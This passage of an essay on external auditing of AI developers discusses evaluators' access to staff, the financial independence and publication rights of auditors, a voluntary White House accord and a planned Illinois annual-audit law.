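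OpenAI also defends itself by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. A spokesperson told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and objects that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Infobae, her group argues in a memo that Apollo's access is not enough for the task and that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The approval process may also affect what employees say in interviews. Approved staff have a reason to choose their words carefully, because OpenAI dismissed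 three safety researchers in October for what it says were violations of its information policy.

The lack of standards explains why the first agreements differ, but not why a company would restrict interviews more than Anthropic does. OpenAI could have copied Anthropic's terms, which were a month old by then. It could reply that several outside teams in one company create a greater risk of leaks than a single team does, but that would not justify the same restrictions for every employee and every subject.

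Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. By that argument, equipping auditors better is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence.

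Her objection is strongest for broad claims, such as that the risk of losing control of a model is low. It is weaker for narrow deployment rules, because an auditor can check whether an officer approved a run without determining how dangerous the model is.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for money might not use all the access it has. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator cannot hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the research assessment, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing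 costs and workspace but not paying its staff.

The consulting firm Accenture has a larger commercial tie. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it has relevant experience but also a reason to want those businesses to trust the models. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, might find that harder.

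Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It has three tiers of evaluators and limits the publication rights of newer partners. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, in the top tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

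A Reuters report carried by NDTV says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. The companies also choose their reviewers, so any organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. METR's comments on its own working relationships show that this incentive can exist without any payment.

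Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But an assessor that a company has tried to buy might expect another offer, and that expectation could influence its work without anyone mentioning it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for friendly auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits but would also have to follow these rules.

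Paying auditors from a common fund, financed by a levy on all large developers, would weaken the financial link between a company and its auditor. It would not give auditors more access, since even an auditor with no financial ties can examine only the records it receives.

### A voluntary accord and an annual duty

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cited this pledge as a reason for its November agreements, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz thinks those agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's earlier promise. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the consequences for a company that dismissed its assessors would be bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

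The Illinois law with the 72-hour reporting deadline, described in the previous section, also requires annual audits from 2028. A company will then be unable to withdraw from an assessment unnoticed, because the state can see that an audit is missing. This would partly satisfy the critics mentioned by Tom's Hardware, who compare private AI auditors to accountants with conflicts of interest and want state regulation instead.

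But a company can meet a legal duty to be audited with a weak audit. New York City also requires employers to commission independent audits, and the published reports show how much depends on what the audited party decides to include. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on whether auditors can interview staff without the company's permission, inspect internal use as well as released products, and report to the state what they have to withhold from the public.

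An annual schedule is also slow for this industry. If a major model appears about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues report, a company could release three between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slower-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. A developer audited only once a year could introduce an unguarded model in February, break the approval rule for months and withdraw the model before the auditor returned in January. The auditor could still find the violations if the company had kept the records.
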